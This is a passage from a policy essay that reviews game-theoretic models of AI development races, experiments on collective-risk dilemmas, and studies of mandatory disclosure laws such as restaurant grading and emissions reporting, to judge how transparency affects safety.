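In that model, even a small lead guarantees victory, as in an auction, whereas in research a slightly weaker laboratory sometimes makes the discovery first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the same tradeoff between safety and speed for two states but add luck. If one state's score is higher by L, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−mL)), where exp is the exponential function and m is the race's decisiveness. At m = 0, each state is equally likely to win, and as m grows, the higher-scoring state's chance of winning approaches 1.

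Suppose two equally capable states with full enmity can see each other. If both choose safety s, each wins half the time. A state that cuts its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by about md/4, where m reflects how much cutting safety helps a state win. Each extra win is worth s, but the cut also adds a risk of d to the half of races the state would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = 2/m. Safety therefore falls as m rises, which makes decisive races far more dangerous.

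| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Risk of disaster between equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 50% |
| 20 | 88% | 90% |
| No luck at all | 100% | 100% |

As luck matters more, states that know only their own capability also become less inclined to gamble, but more slowly. The danger in their case comes mainly from states that fear they are behind, which would have less reason to gamble if they could see that a rival was far ahead. In the main simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, private knowledge is therefore more dangerous than public knowledge when m is below 6, and less dangerous above that. Even then, the difference need not be large. With that simulation's enmity and capability range, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for a race without luck give a risk of about 49 percent whether knowledge is private or public.

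Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge, but it is hardly possible, because a state with a serious weapons programme knows something about how well it is going. In practice, the question is usually whether its rivals should know too.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the harm secrecy can do with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built up quickly. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. In the satellite race, by contrast, the United States hurried because it could see that its rival was slightly ahead. President Eisenhower had given the American programme low priority until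 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa avoided provoking a race by hiding its nuclear programme, which had built its first weapon by 1979.

These cases show that both effects are plausible, but not which one is more common, because the researchers chose them to fit the model. The missile and satellite cases also mainly show that states moved faster or built more, which is not quite the same as taking fewer precautions.

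The early atomic bomb effort better illustrates decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take, had begun to conceal its results, and was spending heavily on the project. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is most useful early, while nobody knows what will work, and more dangerous near the end of the race.

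In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager observe that leading AI laboratories regularly published their results on capabilities and still invested significantly in safety, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues would predict. This is weak evidence, because laboratories have other reasons to invest in safety, including their reputations. The three researchers also caution against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

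They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. A country that loses a race to develop a biological weapon may still have a laboratory that leaks. When the loser's precautions matter too, each state gets less of the benefit of its own care and relies more on its rival's. This raises the risk whatever the states know about each other, much as countries do too little to cut pollution when others share the benefits.

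### Rivals who can see each other stop

In both of these models, each side chooses its level of safety only once, so it can't respond to what the other does. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study a race that unfolds over time. Two firms develop a technology, and each can stop at any time but can't start again. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The hazard, meaning the yearly chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. Once both firms stop, the danger ends and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

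Suppose another year of development would permanently raise a firm's profits by 10 percent if its rival stood still. At a hazard of 5 percent, the firm has a 95 percent chance of keeping the higher profits. On average it ends up with 104.5 percent of what it had, so it continues. At a hazard of 10 percent it would end up with 99 percent, so it would stop. The exact rule is that a firm whose rival has stopped will stop too once the hazard equals the proportional gain in profit from further development.

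If firms see each other's decisions immediately and each knows the other is rational, the race cannot go past this point. Either firm can stop, knowing its rival will see this and have no reason to continue. The firms don't need a treaty, because each can bring about the joint stop it wants by stopping first.

However, the firms may accept a great deal of danger before they stop. If the hazard stayed at 9 percent a year and the gain from development at 10 percent, they would never stop, and the chance of a disaster within ten years would be 61 percent. Transparency lets the firms coordinate, but it gives them no reason to count the harm to anyone else. Even a monopolist would accept much of this danger. In one of the paper's numerical examples, in which two firms sell the same product, removing competition would make little difference, because a monopolist stops when its technology reaches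 a level of 0.51 and rivals who see each other stop no later than 0.59.

A firm may also learn late that its rival has stopped. Until it does, the firm that stopped falls behind, and the other's work still risks disaster. If the delay is long enough, neither firm may want to stop first, and both may race until disaster strikes. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, continued development would bring disaster within a year on average. Stopping together is worth 10 years of current profits to each firm, while racing forever is worth only 1.2 years, so a firm that trusts its rival is willing to stop first as long as the average delay is under 15 years. Each firm would still rather stop second, so the race may last a little longer than it would with instant news. The shorter the delay, the less extra time the race can last.

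### How much trust a pause needs

Trust turns out to matter more than speed. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be irrational, in the sense that it will never stop whatever it sees. A rival convinced that the danger is imaginary would behave in the same way. If the average delay in the example is two years, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

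| Chance that the rival is rational | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms always race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop together, but they may also race for ever, because neither will go first |
| Above 17% | Going first becomes worthwhile if the rival might otherwise hold out, so two rational firms are less likely to race for ever |

At a 50 percent chance, two rational firms have at most a 4 percent chance of racing for ever.

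Faster news about a rival's actions makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also gives a firm that has agreed to stop on a certain date more reason to cheat. The firm can keep racing until it sees whether its rival has stopped, and it loses little by waiting because the news will come soon.

Consider a firm that thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, waiting for it does enough harm that an agreed stop can hold. If news takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, waiting does too little harm to sustain the agreement, but going first is still too risky, so both firms race until disaster. If news takes less than seven months, going first becomes worthwhile. More transparency therefore hurts at first and then helps.

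The harmful range is narrow in this example, covering only firms that think the chance their rival is rational is between about 7 and 12 percent. Firms with more trust benefit from faster news, while below about 5 percent even instant news cannot save them. But these percentages are low because the example makes racing almost suicidal. The minimum level of trust rises to 27 percent if a year of development instead raises a firm's own profits by 10 percent and lowers its rival's by 5 percent, the hazard is 12 percent, and firms discount future profits by 6 percent a year.

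Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 468*, concluded from the paper that a stable slowdown needs some transparency and rivals who can regard each other as trustworthy and rational. This is correct, but when trust is low, a partial increase in transparency can be worse than none.

The results also depend heavily on the assumption that stopping ends the danger. If the technology remains dangerous once it exists, a firm stops only when its proportional gain is no more than the yearly rise in the hazard divided by the sum of the hazard and the discount rate. For example, with a gain of 8 percent, a discount rate of 5 percent and a hazard rising by one percentage point a year, a firm facing a hazard of 5 percent stops, because the ratio is 1/10, or 10 percent. At a hazard of 10 percent, the ratio is 1/15, or 6.7 percent, and the firm keeps racing. A firm already in great danger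 expects a shorter future, so it has less to protect. Telling such firms that the existing danger is worse than they thought could therefore make them less careful.

### Pausing until safety catches up

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, describes something closer to pacing. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose any speed from a complete pause to full speed and change it at any time. Safety research advances at its own steady pace. A disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is above the level that safety research has reached, and it remains possible then even if the firms pause.

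Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, and that safety research advances at half of full speed. The firms can race, or they can keep pace with safety research. If both keep pace, each gives up profit growth of about 5 percent a year. If one slows down while the other races, it gives up about 10 percent. These figures separate three regions:

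| Yearly hazard from racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing; firms cannot sustain permanent pacing |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 10% | Pacing; always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

The boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed, α is a firm's gain from its own progress, and β is its loss from its rival's. If the hazard changes during the race, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

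In the lowest region, the firms value the extra profit more than the safety. The middle region works like an assurance game, and the firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other breaks the arrangement. Above 10 percent, a firm that is slightly ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

Rivals give up less by holding back when safety research moves faster. If that research advanced at 80 percent of full speed, the boundaries would fall to 2 and 4 percent. A government or charity could therefore make pacing possible by funding safety research, without telling anyone anything new about the danger.

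Threats to resume racing work only if firms notice cheating. AI developers often have more capable models in-house than the ones they sell, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag before deployment during which a new model stays hidden. A firm that races in secret during this lag will already have a lead when its rival finds out. In the middle region, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough.

The longest lag that pacing can survive depends on the danger. In the same example, with a discount rate of 12 percent, it is more than eight years at a constant hazard of 7.5 percent, about 17 months at 5.5 percent, and just over three months at 5.1 percent. Hidden models are therefore most likely to ruin an agreement when firms only just prefer pacing to racing. If the hazard is below 5 percent, revealing everything would not help, and if it is above 10 percent, pacing can survive any lag.

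Firms in the middle region can benefit from letting outsiders see their unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of an evaluator such as METR working inside a company, much as Amodei has proposed. They may understate the value of this access, because in their calculations a hidden model creates no danger until its developer deploys it. A real model could do harm while only the company's staff are using it.

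### Why rivals distrust a warning

So far everyone in these models has known how large the danger is. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines what happens when they don't. In its model, two competing AI laboratories each have a private system for detecting danger. Each must decide whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence.

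A warning that persuades a rival to slow down helps the sender whether or not it is true. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a serious danger is near, and its rival then sends a warning. If the rival would send one in 90 percent of cases where the danger was real and 10 percent of cases where it wasn't, the laboratory should raise its estimate to 50 percent. But if the rival would send a warning 90 percent of the time in either case, the estimate should stay at 10 percent.

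Evidence regains some of its value when the laboratory can check it. If the laboratory can expose 80 percent of false warnings without rejecting any true ones, a warning that passes the checks raises the laboratory's estimate to 36 percent. This simple calculation agrees with one of the paper's main results, that a warning is most credible when rivals are nearly able to verify the evidence themselves. Presenting only the most alarming evidence can backfire, because it gives the rival reason to distrust everything else.

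A laboratory that is far ahead could find it difficult to convince its rivals of a danger. If the danger appears only in its most capable model, a rival without a similar model may have no way to reproduce the finding. Armstrong and colleagues consider a large lead reassuring because it lets the leader be careful, but in this case it could also prevent the leader from convincing anyone else. Giving the rival access to the test or the model might solve this problem, but it might also help the rival catch up.

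The paper also describes a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system's present state depends on its past, so it may not change when conditions do. Each laboratory fears losing its place in the race, so it sets too high a threshold of risk for taking action. Even a compelling warning may then fail to lead the laboratories to act together.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic still. It argues that even a "warning shot", a limited disaster that proves the danger to everyone, would not decisively slow a race in which the loser gets almost nothing, unless the disaster led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for harm.

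### Why the models disagree

The models differ partly because they make different things visible. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams see how strong their rivals are and therefore how much they could gain by cutting corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms see what their rivals are doing and can respond. One can consistently think that publishing a detailed ranking of capabilities could speed up a race and that showing a rival proof of a pause could end it.

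Whether Armstrong and colleagues or Emery-Xu and colleagues are right about capabilities depends on how often a small lead decides the race. The race is decisive for a company that expects the first superintelligence to bring permanent dominance and thinks it knows how to build one. Openness is safer when a company expects several developers to share the market or isn't sure its current methods will work.

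Hostility can also make a race more or less dangerous, depending on how well rivals can monitor each other. When teams choose only once, more hostility makes every race more dangerous because each team becomes more desperate to win. In the middle of a continuing race, a firm that loses a lot from its rival's progress has more reason to want both to stop. This helps only if the firm can see and respond to what its rival does.

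Despite these differences, players in all the models accept more danger when getting ahead is worth more. In every model, some restraint is possible without full openness, but openness does not make players care about people outside the race. None of the models includes a public that could punish the players, so they cannot show what public education would do. The players in the models also calculate their interests carefully, whereas people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reacted to their opponents' earlier moves and to being ahead or behind.

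For AI developers, the models support showing rivals verifiable evidence that a pause is real and that a danger is genuine. They provide much less support for publishing how close each company is to the next breakthrough, especially if everyone believes the race is nearly over.

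## Experiments in which players know the shared danger

Real people don't always calculate as carefully as the players in a mathematical model. Since 2008, researchers have paid volunteers to play games in which a group faces a loss that its members can avoid only by working together. The players learn all the rules, including everything known about how large the loss is and what it would take to prevent it. A public campaign could hardly teach them more about the danger, so when they fail to prevent the loss, there must be other causes.

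### A known target and a known risk

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes the original game, in which six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, they all keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they lose it all with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the version. A fair share is €20 each, or €2 a round.

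| Chance of loss if the group fails | Left after paying a fair share, if the group succeeds | Left on average after paying nothing, if the group fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 |

When the risk is 10 percent, a group does better by keeping its money and accepting the risk. Success is worth five times as much as failure when the risk is 90 percent. Yet *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later repeat of the experiment, reports that only about half of the groups facing the 90 percent risk reached the target, and that most groups failed overall. A player who expects the others to fall short only loses money by contributing, so a group can fail for lack of trust even when it fully understands a grave danger.

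Letting players state their intentions seems to help. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) had 240 students, again in groups of six, play a version with a 50 percent risk. A computer made everyone's choices for the first three rounds. In equal groups, it took €2 a round from each player. In unequal groups, it took €4 a round from three "poor" players and nothing from three "rich" ones, which left the poor with €28 each and the rich with €40. In half of the groups, players then announced twice how much they planned to give, but these announcements were not binding.

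| Groups that reached the target | No announcements | Announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With only ten groups of each kind, chance could explain some of these differences. But most players kept roughly to what they had announced, and groups did better the more closely their members did so. In unequal groups, early generosity from the rich players mattered a great deal. They gave an average of €3.17 in the first round they controlled in groups that succeeded, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. Although all the players had the same facts about the danger, they disagreed about who should pay to prevent it. When Tavoni and colleagues asked afterwards whether the rich should have paid more, 90 percent of the poor players agreed but only 62 percent of the rich did.

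### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The players in those games know exactly how much they must contribute to avoid the loss, which people facing real dangers rarely know. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how much this matters with 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten cheap chips, costing €0.10 each, and ten expensive ones, costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. The group had only 100 cheap chips, so it also needed expensive ones to avoid the loss. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

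Suppose nine players contribute 15 chips each. The tenth can bring the total to 150 by contributing 15 more, which costs €6, returns €0.75 and prevents a loss of €15, so even a selfish player would contribute. This is an assurance game, because the same player would have no reason to contribute if the other nine gave nothing.

In another version, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Above 100, each additional chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the player who contributes the chip, who also receives the usual €0.05, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group. Each player therefore gains by leaving the expense to others, which turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

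When players knew the threshold, eight of the ten groups avoided disaster. The other two each failed because one player gave far less than pledged. When only the size of the loss was uncertain, ranging from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. But when only the threshold was uncertain, nine of ten groups were certain to lose, and the tenth had a 93 percent chance of losing. When both were uncertain, seven groups were certain to lose, and the other three had at least an 80 percent chance of losing.

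Players facing an uncertain threshold understood that they needed to do more. They proposed an average target of 166 chips but contributed only 77, while groups that knew the threshold proposed 152 and contributed 151.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then asked how narrow the range has to be before cooperation returns. In the same game, an expensive chip is worth its price if €15 divided by the width of the range, plus €0.05, is at least €1, so the range can be no wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. They compared five versions of the game, each played by ten groups of ten students.

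| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its contributor | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the chip that completes the 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the 145-to-155 version each had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping catastrophe. In the 140-to-160 version, no group escaped. Players in that version knew the threshold to within 10 chips, which would be a very precise forecast for most real catastrophes.

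By the same formula, the widest workable range grows in proportion to the loss, so a rough warning might be enough when the loss is large. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the limit would be about 158 chips, and selfish players would have a reason to pay even if they knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200. News that a danger is ten times worse than people thought could therefore help as much as a much more precise forecast. But the formula counts only a player's own loss, so news of harm to outsiders would not change the limit.

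Better information often arrives after people have settled into a pattern. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested the effect of late information with 240 people in Western Australia. Groups of six played ten rounds with $40 each. If a group missed the threshold, every player lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Halfway through, some groups received a warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds.

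| Threshold | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|
| Known to be $120 | 90% |
| Between $0 and $240 throughout | 42% |
| Narrowed halfway to $84–$156 | 38% |
| Narrowed halfway to $108–$132 | 61% |

The more precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but with ten groups of each kind, the improvement from 42 to 61 percent could be due to chance. Even with that warning, only two of the ten groups collected the $132, or $22 each, that would have removed all risk. The average contribution was a little under $21.

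Hurlstone and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which players contributed more when the threshold was uncertain than when there was no threshold. A vague warning of disaster may therefore lead people to do something, but much less than they need to do.

### Reviewing promises

An obvious remedy for broken promises is to make the promises public and let others judge them, as countries do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested this with 195 students in groups of five. Each player had five cheap chips and 15 expensive ones, at the same prices as before. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each player was certain to lose €20. Above 50, the risk fell steadily, reaching zero only if the group contributed all 100 of its chips. In that range, contributing an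 expensive chip was worth only €0.45 to the player, less than its price, so the game was a prisoner's dilemma.

In every version, players saw one another's pledges and contributions. In three of the four, they also graded each other on the German school scale of 1 to 6, with no penalty for a bad grade. Depending on the version, they gave the grades after the pledges, halfway through the contributions, or at the end.

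The prospect of a review led players to set higher targets, which led to higher pledges, but contributions changed much less. Grades given after the pledges or at the halfway point did not significantly change contributions. With grades at the end, contributions were 19 percent higher and the average risk of disaster fell from 84 to 62 percent, but this result falls just short of statistical significance. Players based the halfway grades on contributions rather than pledges, but they had no way to enforce the pledges.

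Across all four versions, only 11 of 39 groups contributed the 75 chips needed for an even chance of escape. Those groups had almost no free riders, whom Barrett and Dannenberg defined as players who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The six groups that contributed 50 chips or fewer averaged 1.7 free riders each. Free riders hurt the group by contributing little and by discouraging others. More communication may not change their behavior. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, sharing feelings and expectations helped cooperative players to persevere, but genuine free riders ignored it.

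Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?*, also found that pledge and review failed to improve cooperation, although they think it can act as a safeguard. But Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, got a better result by letting players block pledges during the review. Two players each have 12 points, and every point that either contributes pays 0.75 to both. The pledges take effect only if both players approve them. In the simplest version, if either objects, both keep their 12 points.

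Suppose one player pledges 12 points and the other pledges 6. If both approve, the first ends up with 13.5 points and the second with 19.5. By objecting, the first player gives up only 1.5 points and deprives the second of 7.5. Players can therefore use the veto to punish a low pledge at little loss to themselves. The veto also makes a generous pledge safe, because nobody has to contribute until they have seen the other's pledge. Pairs with a veto earned more than pairs without one, and in this version the benefit lasted through all twenty repetitions. AI developers could do the same by each pledging a pause that takes effect only when all of them approve the others' terms.

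Publicity can also have more effect when people are named. In *Shame and honour drive cooperation*, groups of six played a game with no disaster, knowing that the two least generous players would be identified after the tenth round. These groups contributed an average of $33.80 of a possible $60, compared with $22.10 in groups that stayed anonymous. Promising to reveal the two most generous players worked almost as well. The students in the grading experiment knew each other only by letters, which may be one reason their grades had so little effect.

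### An AI race in the laboratory

Unlike these games, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, from July 2026, used a race, in which a player could win by being less careful than a rival. Pairs of online volunteers ran competing technology companies. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned an extra 1.4 points. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and if the players were level, they shared the prize.

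A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The players knew the maximum, and they could see each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk.

Even at the highest risk, players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. If both players chose Safe for nine rounds, each got 59 points. A player who chose Unsafe just once against a rival who always chose Safe would win the race with 110.4 points. In the riskiest version, this player would have a 10 percent chance of losing those points, which still leaves an average of about 99, but the rival could also choose Unsafe.

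The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with 60 percent, but they found no difference. Players who liked gambling in a separate test did not choose Unsafe significantly more often either. Players did behave differently in the 10 percent version, which the researchers added later, but the reported direction of the difference is inconsistent. According to one caption, players chose Unsafe more often at the higher risks, but according to the regression estimates and the discussion, they chose it less often.

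The other player's previous move was a better predictor of a player's choice. In the main analysis of 338 people, the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the other player had chosen it in the round before.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind, a result that was only just statistically significant. For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates point the other way, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose it again. The researchers had not planned either analysis in advance and warn that neither shows cause and effect.

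If the copying is real, letting rivals see each other could spread caution or recklessness, depending on how they begin. The experiment can't show whether secrecy would have been safer, because every pair could see everything. It may also understate the danger of a real race, because its players took large risks with their own winnings, whereas most of the harm from an AI developer's risks would fall on others.

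### From students to companies and states

Most of these players were students at one German university, with a few tens of euros at stake. The size of the sums does not affect the widest workable range in Barrett and Dannenberg's chip game, because the formula depends only on how the loss compares with the cost of preventing it. The range would still be 15.8 chips if every sum were a billion times larger.

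A purely selfish group facing a threshold between 100 and 200 would contribute nothing, but the students gave about 77 chips, mostly cheap ones. Executives who answer to shareholders might be less generous with billions of dollars, though they might also be more careful because the disaster would be real.

Other differences make cooperation easier outside the laboratory. The few companies at the frontier of AI know who the others are, and they can negotiate for years and sign contracts, while the students usually had two chances to send a number. But the students had the advantage of knowing that the danger was real. The experimenters set the threshold or its range, told everyone at once, and were certain to impose the loss. AI developers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and each has reason to distrust a rival's warning.

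States also act through representatives. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, 630 students played the collective-risk game, some through representatives they had elected. Voters tended to choose selfish representatives, who held back contributions and left fairer players to make up the shortfall. A public that fully understands a danger may still want its own government to contribute as little as possible to preventing it.

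Real climate pledges are more encouraging than the laboratory results in one respect. Inside Climate News' *Is the Paris Agreement Working?* reports research co-authored by Dannenberg that found that the countries with the most ambitious plans were also the most likely to carry them out. *The Ambition Trap* (2025), however, warns that without enforcement, governments may keep promising more than they are willing or able to deliver.

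Nobody can yet say how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it. Telling the public and developers only that such a point exists puts them in roughly the same position as the players who were given the 100-to-200 range. Research that locates the point more precisely would help more than repeated warnings, but the experiments suggest that moderate progress might change very little until the range becomes narrow. Barrett and Dannenberg draw a similar conclusion about the climate and recommend that countries create their own penalties, such as trade restrictions. A government can set an exact limit and penalize those who exceed it, even when scientists don't know exactly where the danger begins.

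## What mandatory disclosure has changed in other industries

The volunteers in those experiments all had the same facts, but in most industries a company knows far more about the harm it might do than the people it could hurt. Governments therefore often make companies publish what they know. Researchers have studied how companies behaved before and after several of these laws took effect.

### Getting facts into everyday decisions

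Fung and colleagues argue that the action cycle works only if information becomes embedded first in the decisions of the people who use it and then in those of the company that discloses it. Information is embedded when people routinely take it into account, as shoppers do with prices. Shops know this, so they think about how customers will react before they raise a price.

*Digitizing Disclosure* reports a test in San Francisco, where researchers worked with the city and the review site Yelp to show restaurants' hygiene scores on Yelp, so people saw them while choosing where to eat. Their intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent compared with higher-scoring ones. An alert that appeared only for the low scorers reduced it by a further 9 percent, and a restaurant that had received one alert became less likely to receive a second.

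Fung and colleagues found that disclosure is "frequently ineffective or counterproductive", often because the information is incomplete, hard to understand or irrelevant to its audience. They think a policy can succeed if it provides accurate information, stays ahead of companies looking for loopholes and, above all, serves the needs of ordinary citizens.

Two law professors think such repairs are hopeless. Schneider and Ben-Shahar (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, blame the failure on the politics behind these laws, the incentives of the companies that carry them out and, most of all, readers' limited ability to use what they receive. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that the two professors overreach and ignore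 many cases where disclosure seems to work.

Critics of mandatory disclosure cite software licences, which are useless to customers who click through without reading them. Their argument is strongest against disclosure that relies on each person to make a better choice alone. It is weaker against disclosure that helps a few attentive people put pressure on a company. A pollution report, for example, can change a company's behaviour even if its only reader is a local journalist. This second kind of disclosure matters more for dangers that people cannot avoid individually.

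### Did the harm really fall?

For years, people on both sides of this debate treated Los Angeles County's restaurant grades as a success. In 2003 the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated that the grades, which took effect in January 1998, had cut hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20 percent. They compared the change in admissions in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California and attributed the difference to the grades. This method works only if admissions in both places would have followed the same trend without the grades.

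Restaurant hygiene grades probably did not cause the fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital records used in a 2003 study from five years to 26 and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit Southern California before the grades began. Admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. They also fell sharply in nearby counties that had not changed their grading, and the 2003 study's method, applied to those counties, showed almost the same benefit from a policy they never had. Once the 2019 paper allowed for the outbreak and corrected the statistical model, the effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

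In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state, but they report that the difference is insignificant when they compare Los Angeles only with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the grades may also have benefited neighbouring counties. This could explain some of the fall in 1998, but not the part that came before the grades.

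Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the 2003 findings that inspection scores rose and customers responded to the grades, so the policy may well have made restaurants cleaner, but it is unknown whether it prevented any hospitalizations. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from Seattle to South Korea, have adopted restaurant grading since the 2003 study. Officials and commentators cited the study's finding on hospitalizations in 61 percent of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

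Better data might not settle the question. In an earlier version of their analysis, Ho and colleagues explain that a small number of outbreaks cause the vast majority of hospital admissions, so even a well-designed study can miss a substantial effect. They ran into this problem when planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle.

Industrial pollution is often hard to track through disclosure because companies do the measuring themselves. Since 1987 the Toxics Release Inventory has required American plants to report how much of each listed chemical they release. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by 42 percent from their 1988 level, according to US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) figures quoted by the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared such reports with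 readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that when plants reported large drops, the monitors did not always show similar ones.

Even the real reductions may have had causes other than disclosure. Nobody tracked these releases before the inventory began, so researchers can't tell whether they were already declining. The Mackinac Center attributes the reductions mostly to productivity gains and better technology.

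In the 1990s, 14 states began to require plants to plan how they would manage toxic chemicals, in addition to reporting their releases. *Are management-based regulations effective?* compares about 31,000 plants and finds that those required to plan cut their releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. These figures also come from the plants' own reports, but they suggest that disclosure alone did not lead many plants to do all they could.

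### Cutting what the law makes visible

Studies of greenhouse gas reporting can avoid some of these problems. Since 2013, British companies listed on major stock exchanges have had to state their total emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compares these companies with listed companies in other European countries from 2009 to 2018, using emissions data that independent verifiers checked both before and after the law. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins.

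The law revealed almost no new information, because a public register already listed the emissions of each power station, steel mill and other large site, and anyone could have added up a company's total. Downar and colleagues think the annual report publicly shamed companies by putting that total where investors, customers and employees would notice it.

However, publicity was only one of the pressures on these companies. They already paid for emissions under the European Union's carbon trading system, and British power producers faced additional charges during the same years. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimate the same law's effect at about 16 percent. The 8 percent estimate is more trustworthy because, as Downar and colleagues point out, the 16 percent estimate relies on figures that companies volunteered and on estimates by private organisations.

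Since 2010, a similar programme in the United States has covered sites that emit more than 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year. Again, most of the information was already public but hard to use. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, compared power plants that had to report with plants that didn't, using data from 2004 to 2018. The reporting plants cut their emissions per unit of electricity by 7 percent compared with the exempt plants. Those that burned coal or oil were also more likely to change their main fuel.

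But at companies that owned both kinds of plant, the emission rate at exempt plants rose by 25 to 56 percent. The researchers found no reduction in the average rate across all of a company's plants. In the later journal version, Yang and colleagues conclude that companies moved emissions between plants to lower the figures they had to disclose.

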